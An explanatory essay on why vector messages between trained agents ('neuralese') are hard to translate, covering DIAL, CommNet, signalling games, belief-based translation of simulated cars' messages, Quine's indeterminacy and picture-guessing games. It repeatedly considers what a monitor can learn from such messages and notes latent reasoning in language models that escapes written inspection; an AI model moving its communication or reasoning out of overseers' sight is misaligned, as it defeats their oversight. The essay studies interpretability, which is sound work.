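# Why vector messages between learned agents are hard to interpret, and whether readable language is easier

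## How learned agents come to exchange vectors, and what it takes to understand one

In multi-agent learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers train several systems to act in a shared environment. Each system, or agent, observes part of that environment, chooses actions and may exchange messages with the others. A programmer can fix the format of the messages in advance, as designers of robot football teams have done by making every robot broadcast its position. In 2016, researchers working with deep neural networks began to let training determine the format instead. Agents trained this way often send vector messages. Each is a list of numbers, perhaps fifty of them, and nobody has written down what they mean. Such learned codes have been nicknamed "neuralese" since 2017. Reading them has become a more practical problem now that language models can also send each other internal vectors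 instead of sentences.

### Training a channel

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that all receive the same reward but see different things. The agents start with no communication protocol. Their messages don't directly affect the environment or the reward, so a message can only help by changing what another agent does.

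This is hard to learn by trial and error. A useful message earns nothing until the receiver responds to it correctly, and the receiver has no reason to respond until the messages are useful. The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, differentiable inter-agent learning or DIAL, gets round this by wiring the sender's output straight into the receiver's input during training. A neural network learns by small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. For each weight, the training procedure computes a gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. With the two networks joined, the calculation runs backwards out of the receiver, through the message and into the sender:

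$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $E$ is the receiver's error, $m$ is the message and $\theta$ is a weight in the sender. The first factor shows whether a higher or lower value for each number in the message would have reduced the receiver's error. The second factor converts this information into a correction to the sender's weight.

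In one test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four usable one-bit messages. Agents that learned by trial and error failed. The DIAL agents learned a binary code for the ten digits, which the researchers could read by sampling a thousand games and plotting the bits sent for each digit. The code was easy to read because there were only ten possible inputs and each message was a single bit.

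Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, kept the messages continuous. In their system, CommNet, each agent holds an internal vector, receives the average of the other agents' vectors, and computes a new vector from the two. They pointed out that the agents can equally well be seen as parts of one large network. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that the same is true of any continuous channel, because the vector passed between two agents amounts to one more layer inside a bigger network. So there is no more reason to expect a message to resemble language than to expect it of the middle layer of an image classifier. Training raises the reward, and sending English would help with that only if the receiver could already interpret English.

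### Why there is no dictionary

Philosophers had worked out the logic of this situation decades earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells David Lewis's 1969 example. A sexton hangs no lanterns in the belfry if the British troops are staying at home, one if they are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea, so that Paul Revere will know what to do. The signal works because the sexton and Revere follow matching rules, not because two lanterns resemble the sea. If both had swapped the meanings of one and two lanterns, the warning would have worked just as well.

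*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) sets the game out formally. Nature picks one of $N$ states. The sender sees the state and sends one of $N$ signals, and the receiver, who sees only the signal, picks one of $N$ acts. Both get 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise. With three states there are six perfect systems, one for each way of pairing signals with states, and all six earn the same payoff. Another arrangement is also stable, in which the sender gives the same signal in every state and the receiver ignores it. Neither can do better by changing alone, so a stable pattern of signalling doesn't prove that the signals carry information.

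Machine learning researchers turned Lewis's set-up into the referential game. In the version that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, a speaker network receives two pictures, say a dog and a car, with the car marked as the target. The speaker sends a symbol to a listener network, which also receives the two pictures, in random order. Both networks earn a reward if the listener picks the car. In other versions, the listener must rebuild the target from the message. Either way, the researchers give the networks no guidance about what each symbol should mean.

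With vectors the number of equally good codes is infinite. Take a sender in one car that emits (1, 0) when it is entering a junction and (0, 1) when it is not, and a receiver in another car that brakes whenever the first number is larger than the second. Now rotate every message by 45 degrees:

$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (1,0)\mapsto(0.71,\,0.71),\qquad (0,1)\mapsto(-0.71,\,0.71)$$

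The old receiver now fails, because the numbers in (0.71, 0.71) are equal and it does not brake. But suppose the receiver first applies the inverse rotation, $R^{-1}$. It recovers (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly and brakes exactly when it did before. It need not even carry out a separate step, since the rotation and the old rule together reduce to "brake if the first number is positive". The general case takes one line. If the sender computes $s(x)$ from its observation $x$ and the receiver acts on $g(m)$, then for any invertible $R$

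$$g\big(R^{-1}(R\,s(x))\big)=g(s(x)).$$

The two pairs of cars drive identically and earn identical rewards, but an analyst who charts their messages number by number will report different things. In the original code the second number goes up when the junction is clear, while in the rotated code it is always 0.71. A rotation preserves the distances between messages, but $R$ could instead stretch one axis a hundredfold, which would change the distances too. No choice of $R$ can change which situations lead, through some message, to which acts.

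The argument shows that different codes can earn the same reward, not that training is equally likely to produce any of them. DIAL adds noise to each number separately during training and converts each number to 0 or 1 afterward. A code with 0 and 1 swapped would still work under these conditions, but one rotated by 45 degrees would not. Language models are a larger exception, because a fixed matrix turns a model's last internal vector into scores for the words in its vocabulary, which ties that one vector to language. Two networks trained from scratch have no such tie, and a dictionary compiled for one pair may not work for the next.

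### What language models can send, and how much of it

A language model processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys latent communication, in which language models exchange internal vectors, and distinguishes three main things that one model can pass to another.

An embedding is the vector that the model looks up for a token before the first layer. The token "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence. A hidden state, also called an activation, is the vector that a layer outputs for a token. It includes information from earlier tokens, so "bank" after "river" and "bank" after "savings" have different hidden states. The KV cache stores two more vectors for each token in each layer, a key and a value. A token's key affects how strongly later tokens draw on it, and its value holds the information they draw. The model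 keeps these vectors to avoid processing the earlier text again. A second copy of the model that receives the cache can continue from that text without processing it. The cache is also by far the largest of the three, because it grows with the length of the text and the number of layers.

The usual argument for sending vectors is that each word carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of $V$ carries at most $\log_2 V$ bits, which it reaches when all tokens are equally likely. For vocabularies of roughly 33,000 to 131,000 tokens, that limit is 15 to 17 bits per token. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, takes up 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits. (Liu writes, more loosely, that the capacity "exceeds 40,000 bits".) By this raw count, one hidden state can hold as many bits as about 7,700 tokens at 17 bits each.

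That figure measures how much space a message takes up, which can exceed the information it carries. Each of the two rotated messages above takes up 64 bits when stored as 32-bit numbers, but the sender has only two situations to report, so a message carries at most one bit of information. Noise can reduce a channel's capacity further. Foerster and colleagues calculated that once the noise on their channel exceeds a standard deviation of 2, a receiver can reliably tell apart only two values of a continuous message, which leaves about one bit.

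The same reasoning limits how much information a hidden state can carry. A model computes its hidden states from its input by a fixed procedure, so after reading a 20-token prompt, a given model can be in at most as many different states as there are 20-token prompts. At 17 bits a token, the state carries at most 340 bits of information, although the vector has room for 131,072. If the receiving model has the same prompt and the same weights, it could compute the vector itself. Receiving the vector saves it that computation, which may be valuable, but adds no information about the world. Liu, who argues for latent communication, also grants that richness of representation "is not the same as useful information", and warns that a larger cache can harm a receiver whose layers or token positions do not line up with the sender's.

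### Four claims about one message

Sukhbaatar and colleagues made an early attempt to read continuous messages, and their work shows how much "understanding" one can involve. Their agents drove cars through a junction on a 14-by-14 grid. Each car saw only the adjacent squares and either moved forward or braked at every step. With the simplest type of network, collisions occurred in 20.6 per cent of runs without a communication channel and 2.2 per cent with one. Most of the vectors were close to zero, and the rest fell into clusters. The researchers examined three clusters by running the simulation with two cars and recording vectors and positions whenever one car braked. Each cluster's vectors consistently came from a car in one location, or in either of two locations for one of the clusters. They were also strongly associated with the other car braking where a collision threatened.

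An analyst might conclude any of the following from this:

1. The vector contains information about where the sending car is.
2. The receiving car uses that information.
3. "I am entering the junction" is a true English rendering of the vector.
4. The sending car meant to tell the other one where it was.

The claim about information is the easiest to establish. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) defines a signal as carrying information about the world if the probability of some state given the signal differs from its probability without it. If four positions are equally likely and a vector rules out three of them, the probabilities go from a quarter each to (0, 1, 0, 0), a gain of two bits. Records of positions and vectors are enough to check this, and the clusters meet the definition. Researchers call this kind of dependence positive signalling.

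It does not show what the receiver does with the information. Shea and colleagues imagine a receiver that responds to every signal with the worst possible act. The signals carry as much information as they would if the receiver always chose the best act. To show that the receiver uses a message (positive listening), an analyst has to change the message, hold everything else fixed and see whether the receiver's behaviour changes. The traffic recordings do not include this test. Two cars nearing the same junction might brake in a regular pattern for reasons unrelated to the vector. And because the researchers recorded only moments when a car braked, the data cannot show how often the same vector arrived without any car braking.

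In some tasks, agents' scores alone can show that they are communicating. In another of Sukhbaatar and colleagues' games, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different one of five levers, knowing only their own identity number. Without communication, the best possible plan covers about 67 per cent of the levers on average. CommNet agents trained on reward alone covered 94 per cent, so they must have been using the channel.

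Knowing how a vector is used does not settle how to translate it into English. "I am entering the junction", "stop" and "I have right of way" all fit the traffic recordings. They can be told apart only in situations that the recordings may not include, such as when a car enters the junction while the other is too far away to need to brake. If the car sends the same vector there, "stop" looks wrong, and if it doesn't, "I am entering the junction" looks wrong. A fluent translation also tends to imply more than the evidence supports. "I" and "right of way" imply a self and a rule of the road, but neither the clusters nor the braking is evidence of these.

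The standard starting point for the claim about what the sender meant is Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which separates the sense in which spots mean measles from the sense in which a conductor who rings the bell three times means that the bus is full. In the second sense, the conductor must intend the hearers to believe that the bus is full, partly because they recognise that intention. Showing that a vector varies with a car's position shows only that it has meaning in the first sense.

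Other accounts of meaning require less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* discusses Grice alongside Ruth Millikan, who explains meaning by the function an expression serves. Shea and colleagues define a "functional" content by the states of the world that help to sustain a pair's signalling habits. Two trained cars could satisfy such a definition without having any intentions. An analyst who has shown that the vector serves to prevent collisions can fairly call that its meaning in the functional sense. But saying that one car was warning the other uses Grice's sense, which requires evidence about the sender that neither the clusters nor the collision rate provides.

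## Translating the messages of two simulated cars by the beliefs they produce

Sukhbaatar and colleagues interpreted their cars' messages by hand, clustering the vectors and then looking up where the cars had been. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) tried to automate this work and translate the messages into English. Their leading example is again two cars at a junction, but here neither car can see the other. If the cars exchanged English, a listener could tell whether they were giving their exact coordinates at every step or only announcing when they entered and left the junction, but with vectors, both strategies look like columns of decimals. Andreas and colleagues suggested the nickname "neuralese" for such a code.

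The word "neuralese" has since picked up a second meaning. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) uses it for reasoning that a language model does internally instead of writing it down. The article followed a news report that OpenAI had designed its Astra model to do more of its reasoning this way. (OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023.) In the 2017 sense, one agent sends a message to another, so an analyst can study what each agent does with it, as the translation method requires.

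### The games

In the driving game, each car starts somewhere on an 8-by-8 grid and has to reach a goal without hitting the other car. At every step it can move forward, move back, turn left, turn right or wait. Its network receives the car's position, orientation and goal, the current road map (one of five), and the other car's last message. The network then assigns a value to each action, updates a memory vector and sends a message of 64 numbers.

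To find out what people say in the same position, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play in pairs for 25 cents a game. The instructions described a thick fog that hid the other car. Players had to send at least one message per game, and each message had to be one to three words long. The researchers collected 382 games and more than 2,000 messages, and kept 100 of the games for testing.

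They also used two simpler referential games. In one, both players see two colours, and the speaker has to indicate which is the target. In the other, they see two photographs of birds. The researchers took the English for these games from existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions.

In each game, the translator could choose only from a fixed list of phrases. For colours, the list contained every individual word that appeared at least five times in the data. For birds, it contained the 50 most common two-word phrases, and for driving, every message the workers sent more than three times.

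### Why matching situations is not enough

Machine translation systems usually learn from parallel data, such as the same speech in French and English. No such data exists for English and the cars' code, because nobody speaks both. An obvious substitute is a dictionary that pairs messages sent in the same situation, such as what people say at the edge of the junction and the vector the network sends there.

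Two speakers in the same situation may report different things about it. Slides by Andreas and colleagues illustrate this with a difficult formula, to which some speakers respond "not sure" or "dunno" and another responds "yes". A translator that counts which answers occur together will translate "yes" as "not sure". The cars could easily differ from people in this way. Where a person types "in the intersection", a network might send a vector that specifies its move from one square to the next.

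So the translator needs some idea of what each message conveys in its own language before it can compare messages across languages. The method doesn't require matched messages, but people and agents must still play the same game.

### Belief or action

Andreas and colleagues considered two accounts of what a message means. In the one they call semantic, the meaning is the belief the message produces in a listener about the speaker's situation, and in the one they call pragmatic, it is what the message leads the listener to do. They show with a small example that the two accounts can conflict.

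A speaker is secretly assigned one of three shapes, and a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The blue language has a name for every shape, while the red language has only two words, "few" and "many", for the number of sides. "Few" describes one large shape, and "many" describes both the hexagon, which is also large, and a small shape. Which red word should a translator use for the blue word "hexagon"?

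"Many" gives the listener a belief as close to the truth as the red language allows, but leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. "Few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever, but it is false because the red language's word for "few" doesn't apply to a hexagon's sides. A translator trained only on whether the listener pulls the correct lever would therefore learn to choose "few," the wrong translation.

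Andreas and colleagues chose to translate messages by the beliefs they produce because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them. That choice seems clearly right for anyone who wants to monitor agents, since a team working smoothly with a translator is no evidence that the translations are true.

### Calculating the belief

The belief is a probability for each situation the speaker might be in. Let $x_a$ be what the speaker observes, $x_b$ what the listener observes and $z_a$ the speaker's message. Bayes' rule then gives

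$$\beta(z_a,x_b)=p(x_a\mid z_a,x_b)=\frac{p(z_a\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)}{\sum_{x'_a}p(z_a\mid x'_a)\,p(x'_a,x_b)}.$$

The formula uses only how likely a speaker is to send the message in each situation and how common each situation is, so it works equally well for a phrase and for a vector. It doesn't depend on what any single number in the vector represents, so rotating the whole code does not change the beliefs.

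Suppose that, as far as the listening car can tell, the other car is equally likely to be in the junction, just short of it or far away. The network sends a certain vector in these three situations with probabilities in the ratio 7 to 2 to 1. The vector therefore produces the belief (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). In the human games, people type "crossing" 6 per cent of the time when they are in the junction, 3 per cent when just short of it and 1 per cent when far away. They type "you go" 10, 10 and 80 per cent of the time in the same three situations, and otherwise they say nothing. These phrases produce the beliefs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) respectively.

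To compare two beliefs, the method uses the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\beta')=\sum_{x_a}\beta(x_a)\ln\frac{\beta(x_a)}{\beta'(x_a)}$$

For "crossing" this comes to

$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.6}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1}\approx 0.108-0.081+0=0.027,$$

and for "you go" to

$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.1}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.8}\approx 1.362+0.139-0.208=1.29.$$

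"Crossing" is clearly the better match. A translator that picked the phrase people type most often in situations where the vector would be sent would have chosen "you go", with a probability of 17 per cent against 5 per cent, because people type it much more often. The listening car would then have assigned an 80 per cent probability to the other car being far away, when that car was probably in the junction.

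The divergence penalises overstatement more than vagueness. If people typed "hello" equally often in all three situations, the phrase would carry no information and would score 0.30. A phrase that left the listener 98 per cent sure that the other car was in the junction, and 1 per cent sure of each alternative, would score 0.59, even though it points to the most likely situation. If a phrase ruled out a situation that the vector left possible, its score would be infinite.

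A phrase can produce different beliefs in listeners who see different things, so the full criterion averages over contexts:

$$q(z,z')=\sum_{x_a,x_b}p(x_a,x_b\mid z,z')\;D_{KL}\big(\beta(z,x_b)\,\|\,\beta(z',x_b)\big)$$

The weights favour situations in which a speaker might send either message. There are too many situations to add up, so the program samples some, along with alternative situations the speaker might have been in. It scores every phrase on the list against the vector and returns the phrase with the lowest $q$. It translates English into vectors the same way, in reverse.

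To estimate the sending probabilities for people, Andreas and colleagues trained a small network on the recorded games to predict a player's words from the player's situation. For the cars, they trained a similar network to imitate the agent. They also added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3, to each of the 64 numbers in a message, so that neighbouring situations could produce the same vector. Without noise, if the network never sent exactly the same vector from two different situations, each vector would identify one situation with certainty, and beliefs would be useless for finding near matches.

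### What a close match guarantees

The hexagon example suggests that the listener may act badly if the translator chooses messages only by the beliefs they produce. Andreas and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting loss in their Proposition 1. If $q$ is at most $D$ and rewards run from 0 to 1, a listener who relies on the translation earns on average at most $\sqrt{2D}$ less than a listener who knows the speaker's language.

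The proof starts with Pinsker's inequality, by which two beliefs with divergence $D$ differ by at most $\delta = \sqrt{D/2}$ in the probability they give to any event. Replacing one belief with the other can then change the expected reward of any action by at most $\delta$. The listener with the translation picks the action with the highest expected reward under the translated belief. Under that belief, the expected reward of the truly best action is at most $\delta$ too low, and that of the chosen action is at most $\delta$ too high, so the listener loses at most $2\delta$, or $\sqrt{2D}$, in expected reward.

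For "crossing", the worst case is $\sqrt{2\times0.027}$, or about 0.23. If the reward were 1 for correctly guessing the other car's situation and 0 otherwise, this translation would lose no reward, because the same situation is most likely under both beliefs. Translating the message as "you go" would lead the listener to guess "far away" and be right 10 per cent of the time instead of 70.

But the guarantee is uninformative once $D$ reaches 0.5, because the permitted loss is then 1, which is the whole reward. This includes the hexagon example that raised the worry. If the three shapes are equally likely, the divergence between "hexagon" and "many" is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

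The proposition also assumes a game with one message and one action, a reward that depends only on that action and the two players' observations, and a listener who always chooses the best action given the right probabilities. The published proof also has a small gap, because it treats an average over contexts in which either message might be sent as an average over all the contexts the listener meets. This is harmless when the two players' observations are independent, but the observations of two cars sharing a road need not be. Andreas and colleagues present the result as a source of intuition about idealised games, and the driving game isn't one of them because it has many steps.

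### How well the translations worked

In the main test, a listener received a translated message and two situations, and had to guess which one the speaker had been in. Random guessing is right half the time. The researchers compared belief matching with a random choice of phrase and with "direct" matching, which picks the message most often used in the same situations. The last column of the table gives the listener's score with untranslated messages in its own language.

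| Game and direction | Random | Direct | Belief | Untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, vector to English | 50% | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Colours, English to vector | 50% | 70% | 73% | 100% |
| Birds, vector to English | 50% | 57% | 75% | 77% |
| Birds, English to vector | 50% | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Driving, vector to English | 50% | 45% | 57% | 77% |
| Driving, English to vector | 50% | 45% | 61% | 85% |

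In the colour and bird games, the English translations of vectors were about as informative as English written by people. The colour translations were slightly more informative, which Andreas and colleagues attribute to the agent finding a better strategy than the people in the dataset. The translations are rough. The best five for one colour message were "magenta", "hot", "rose", "violet" and "purple", and for another "olive", "puke", "pea", "grey" and "brown". For one pair of birds, the top phrases were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", which show that the agent was distinguishing birds by size and general colour.

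The driving result is much worse. Someone who relied on the English translations to work out which of two situations a car was in would be right only 57 per cent of the time. That is about a quarter of the way from guessing to the accuracy reached with human messages. Direct matching did even worse, scoring below chance.

The listener in the vector-to-English tests was a simple statistical model, which the researchers trained on the human data to score how well a set of words fits a situation, ignoring word order. They report that this "model human" matched real people's judgments 83 per cent of the time for colours and 77 per cent for birds and for driving. These figures are identical to its scores on untranslated human messages, so they probably measure how often the model identified the situation a real speaker had been in, not how often it agreed with real listeners. This is some evidence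 that the model matches English to situations roughly as people do, but it doesn't show that people can understand the translations, because no person read them in these tests.

The researchers also tested whether a car could drive with a human partner through the translator. They replayed a human player's recorded moves and messages exactly, while a trained agent drove the other car and received the messages as vectors. With belief matching, the average reward was 1.54 and the cars completed 67 per cent of games. Direct matching gave 1.49 and 67 per cent, and random messages gave 1.35 and 64 per cent. Two agents using their own code averaged 1.93 and completed 71 per cent, while pairs of people completed 77 per cent.

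Completion rates hardly differ between the translators. If each of the 100 test games was replayed once, random and belief-based messages differ by only three completed games. Rewards differ more clearly, but belief matching closes only a third of the reward gap between random messages and a shared code. Because the recorded human ignored all incoming messages, this test does not evaluate English translations of the agent's vectors, which a monitor would read.

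### The nearest phrase, whether or not it fits

One weakness is that the program returns the phrase with the lowest score, however high that score is. If a car's vector gives exact coordinates and no worker ever typed coordinates, the reader will get something like "in the intersection". If a vector carries no information, the reader will still get a phrase. The reader can't tell from the phrase whether the match scored 0.03 or 3. A translator could easily print $q$ beside each phrase, or return nothing when $q$ is above some limit, and either would help a lot in deciding how much to trust the translation. Andreas and colleagues acknowledged that their list of phrases had no structure, and left composing new sentences to future work.

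The method also can't find content outside the situations it considers. The agents have memory, so a car's message might depend on something that happened five steps earlier, or on what the other car sent. But the network that estimates the sending probabilities relates each vector only to the car's current position, orientation, goal and map. This limitation matters little in a one-message colour game. It may explain part of the low score in the driving game, although the researchers didn't test that.

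More important for a monitor, $\beta$ is a belief that an ideal reasoner would form, and it is calculated without examining the inside of the receiving car. If the receiver were replaced with one that ignores every message, every vector would keep its translation as long as the sender behaved as before. So belief matching can show what information a vector contains and which English phrase is closest to it, but it can't show that the receiver uses the information.

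### Several dictionaries for the same behaviour

Even a perfect score would leave a problem raised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example, in which a linguist meets a speaker of an entirely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit". She has worked out the words for yes and no, so she points to another rabbit and asks "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes. She tries it with an owl and the speaker says no.

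A second linguist writes down "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". His translation passes all the same tests, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. Quine held that all the possible evidence about what the speaker would say fits both dictionaries, and that there is no further fact about which is correct.

One objection is that the linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine answered that she would first have to translate "is the same as", and that the second linguist could translate the same expression as "is part of the same rabbit as", so the speaker's yes would fit both dictionaries. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the objection, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine's answer.

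Noam Chomsky objected, on different grounds, that evidence never singles out one theory in any science, yet nobody infers that there is no fact about trees and tables. Quine replied that translation is worse off, because the choice of translation would remain open even after a theory had settled every physical fact. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* takes a middle position, that indeterminacy comes in degrees and is probably not very high.

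Belief matching runs into Quine's problem. It scores a phrase using only the situations in which people use it, so if people used "I'm crossing" and "the front of my car is crossing" in exactly the same situations, the two phrases would receive the same score for every vector. The second phrase never comes up because no worker typed it. Restricting the choices to phrases that people typed has the same effect as the assumption that Quine's linguist makes, which is that the speaker sees the world roughly as she does. That assumption is reasonable for a person but much less safe for a network trained from scratch.

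Quine didn't think this made translation impossible in practice. In extracts collected in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), a course handout, he calls it "a matter of better and worse manuals rather than flatly right and wrong ones". He also expects rival dictionaries to agree best on observation sentences, which are about what is in front of the speaker at the time. A message about which square a car is on belongs in this group, so an analyst should expect fewer competing translations of it to survive than of a message about a plan, or about what the car will do if the other one brakes.

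People who study trained agents also have some advantages over Quine's linguist. The cars and the human players move around the same small grid, and the researchers can list everything on it. The linguist has to wait for a rabbit to appear, but an analyst can save a vector, deliver it again in a thousand different situations and record what the receiver does each time. For example, an analyst can separate "stop" from "I am entering the junction" by placing the other car too far away to need to brake. Such tests can't separate translations that agree in every possible situation, such as "rabbit" and "rabbit parts", but this matters little to a monitor because those translations lead to the same predictions.

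*Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (Andreas and Klein, 2017) ran a test of this kind on a different game. A speaker network saw up to 20 objects, some of them marked, and sent a 64-number vector. A listener network saw the objects without the marks and had to work out which ones were marked. People had described the same scenes in phrases such as "all the pieces that are not tan arches". To compare a vector with a phrase, the researchers kept the vector fixed, replaced the scene with others, and checked whether the listener network still picked the objects that fitted the phrase. They needed new scenes because any two messages that succeed on the original scene pick out the same objects there, even if their meanings differ.

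It did so for 92 per cent of objects, and for every object in 63 per cent of scenes. A rival theory, that the vector listed the original targets and so applied only to exact copies of them, predicted 74 per cent of objects and 27 per cent of scenes. Testing only the original scene could not have distinguished the two theories. Because the results came from the network that received the vectors rather than from an ideal reasoner, they are evidence about how the receiver uses a message, which belief matching doesn't provide.

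Andreas and Klein then altered the vectors. From pairs of messages with opposite meanings, they estimated a single matrix that should turn any message into its negation. They applied it to new vectors and predicted that the listener would pick the objects that the human phrase excluded. The prediction was right for 97 per cent of objects. A dictionary that only paired vectors with phrases would have given no reason to expect this result.

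The strictest comparison required the vector and the human phrase to agree on every object in every sampled scene. Of the unaltered messages, 35 per cent passed. For the other 65 per cent, the phrase would have led a reader to mispredict the listener's choice in at least one scene.

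## Picture-guessing games whose messages match no human word

To translate the two cars' messages, Andreas and colleagues needed recordings of people playing the same game. A simpler way to read a code is to list the things each message appears with and name the message after them. Researchers have often tried this on referential games with photographs, where the sender picks its messages from a fixed list of symbols. These codes should be easier to read than vectors because an analyst can collect every picture for which a sender used symbol 17 and look for what the pictures share.

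### Symbols that seemed to name categories

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built such a game from photographs of 463 kinds of things, including cats, apples and cars. Both agents saw the same two photographs, always of different things, and the sender chose one symbol from a list of 10 or 100. The agents received the photographs as vectors computed by an existing image classifier, not as raw pixels.

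Every pair of agents succeeded in at least 99 per cent of test games. One type of sender, whose design encouraged it to compare the two pictures feature by feature, used up to 58 of its 100 symbols, while a more generic type used two.

The researchers tested whether the symbols stood for categories by using an existing classification of the 463 things into 20 categories, such as weapons and mammals. They grouped the things by the symbol the sender most often used for each, then calculated the groups' "purity", the share of things that belong to the most common category in their group. A group containing a bayonet, a gun, a sword and a cow would be 75 per cent pure. The best sender reached 46 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for symbols assigned at random. Even senders with two symbols did better than chance, with 21 per cent compared with 6 per cent, apparently because their symbols roughly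 separated living from non-living things.

Lazaridou and colleagues took this as a sign that the symbols captured general concepts. However, an earlier pilot study, *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016), had warned that a successful code need not match the meanings of natural language. To encourage more general concepts, Lazaridou and colleagues also ran a version in which the two agents saw different photographs of the same kinds of things. For example, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. Purity rose in all four designs they repeated. But the purity expected from randomly assigned symbols rose too, and the margin over chance shrank in three of the four designs, so the increase is weak evidence that the symbols became more concept-like.

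They had more success when they taught the sender some English. It alternated between playing the game and labelling photographs with 100 ordinary nouns. When the target was one of the labelled things, the sender sent the symbol for the correct noun 47 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent by chance. The researchers then trained agents in the same way on a game whose pictures mostly contained none of the labelled things, and showed people the noun for the sender's symbol. People picked the right picture 68 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. For a picture of the sea, the noun was "dolphin", and all ten people chose correctly even though the noun didn't describe the picture.

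### Success on random noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the game with the feature-comparing sender and 100 symbols. They trained agents on photographs, then tested them on pairs of random noise images. Agents trained on shared photographs picked the right image 95 per cent of the time, and agents trained on different photographs of the same things did so 87 per cent of the time. Noise contains no objects, so the symbols should have been useless here if they had worked only as names for objects.

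A code that compares the two pictures would behave this way. Lazaridou and Baroni later pointed out that agents could solve the game with as few as two symbols by comparing average brightness in patches of the two images. If the sender uses symbol 1 when the target is the brighter picture and symbol 2 when it is the darker one, the receiver will succeed on almost any pair, even when the pictures are noise. Such a code could also produce purity above chance. If photographs of kitchen appliances tend to be brighter than photographs of animals, the sender will mostly use symbol 1 for appliances and symbol 2 for animals. An analyst who groups targets by symbol will then find what look like two categories.

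Bouchacourt and Baroni tested whether the sender compares its two inputs by showing it 1,000 pairs of noise pictures twice, swapping the target the second time. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. They concluded that the symbols express a comparison of the two inputs, but any successful sender must do this, because a symbol that stays the same whichever picture is the target cannot help the receiver choose. A better test would keep the target and replace the other picture. A sender that names the target would repeat its symbol, while one that compares the pictures would often change it.

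Their measurements of the agents' internal vectors are more convincing. They calculated the similarity of every pair of 4,610 test photographs using the classifier's vectors, the sender's and the receiver's, then correlated the three sets of similarities. In successful runs, the sender's and receiver's similarities correlated at 0.98, but each correlated with the classifier's at only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the classifier and −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. In runs where communication failed, the agents' similarities stayed closer to the classifier's but correlated with each other at only 0.39.

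Bouchacourt and Baroni inferred that the agents had extracted no concept-level information at all, which goes further than the noise test allows. If both agents had a dog detector, its output would differ slightly between two blobs of noise, and "the more dog-like one" would still pick out the target. Moreover, agents trained on different photographs scored 83 per cent on new games of that kind, in which the two agents' pictures shared only the kind of thing and whatever tends to come with it. Their symbols must have carried something that two photographs of beavers have in common, though it could have been brown fur or water. (This version was hard to learn. Only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded by the researchers' standard, against 96 with shared photographs.)

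So the symbols did carry information about categories, as the purity scores had indicated, but a category name would still be a bad translation, because a reader could not predict from it that the same symbols work on noise.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that a guessing game need not reward grouping similar pictures together at all. In their version the sender sees only the target. With one wrong candidate, the best possible sender is any that minimises

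$$\sum_m P(m)^2,$$

where $P(m)$ is how often it sends message $m$. What the pictures look like does not enter the formula. A sender could deal a large set of photographs at random into four equal piles and send the number of the target's pile. A receiver that had memorised the piles would have to guess only when both candidates came from the same pile, which happens a quarter of the time, so it would succeed in 87.5 per cent of games. No other four-message code does better. If the receiver must instead rebuild the picture, and loses points for every bit of distance from the original, then under mild assumptions the best senders have to give similar pictures the same message. Ben Zion and colleagues offer this as an explanation of the noise result. It fits only loosely, because the sender in that experiment saw both pictures.

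### Separate words for separate attributes

In English, the meaning of "red square" depends on the meanings of "red" and "square" and how they combine. Linguists call a language with this property compositional. A compositional code would be much easier to read, since an analyst who had learned a few symbols could interpret new combinations of them.

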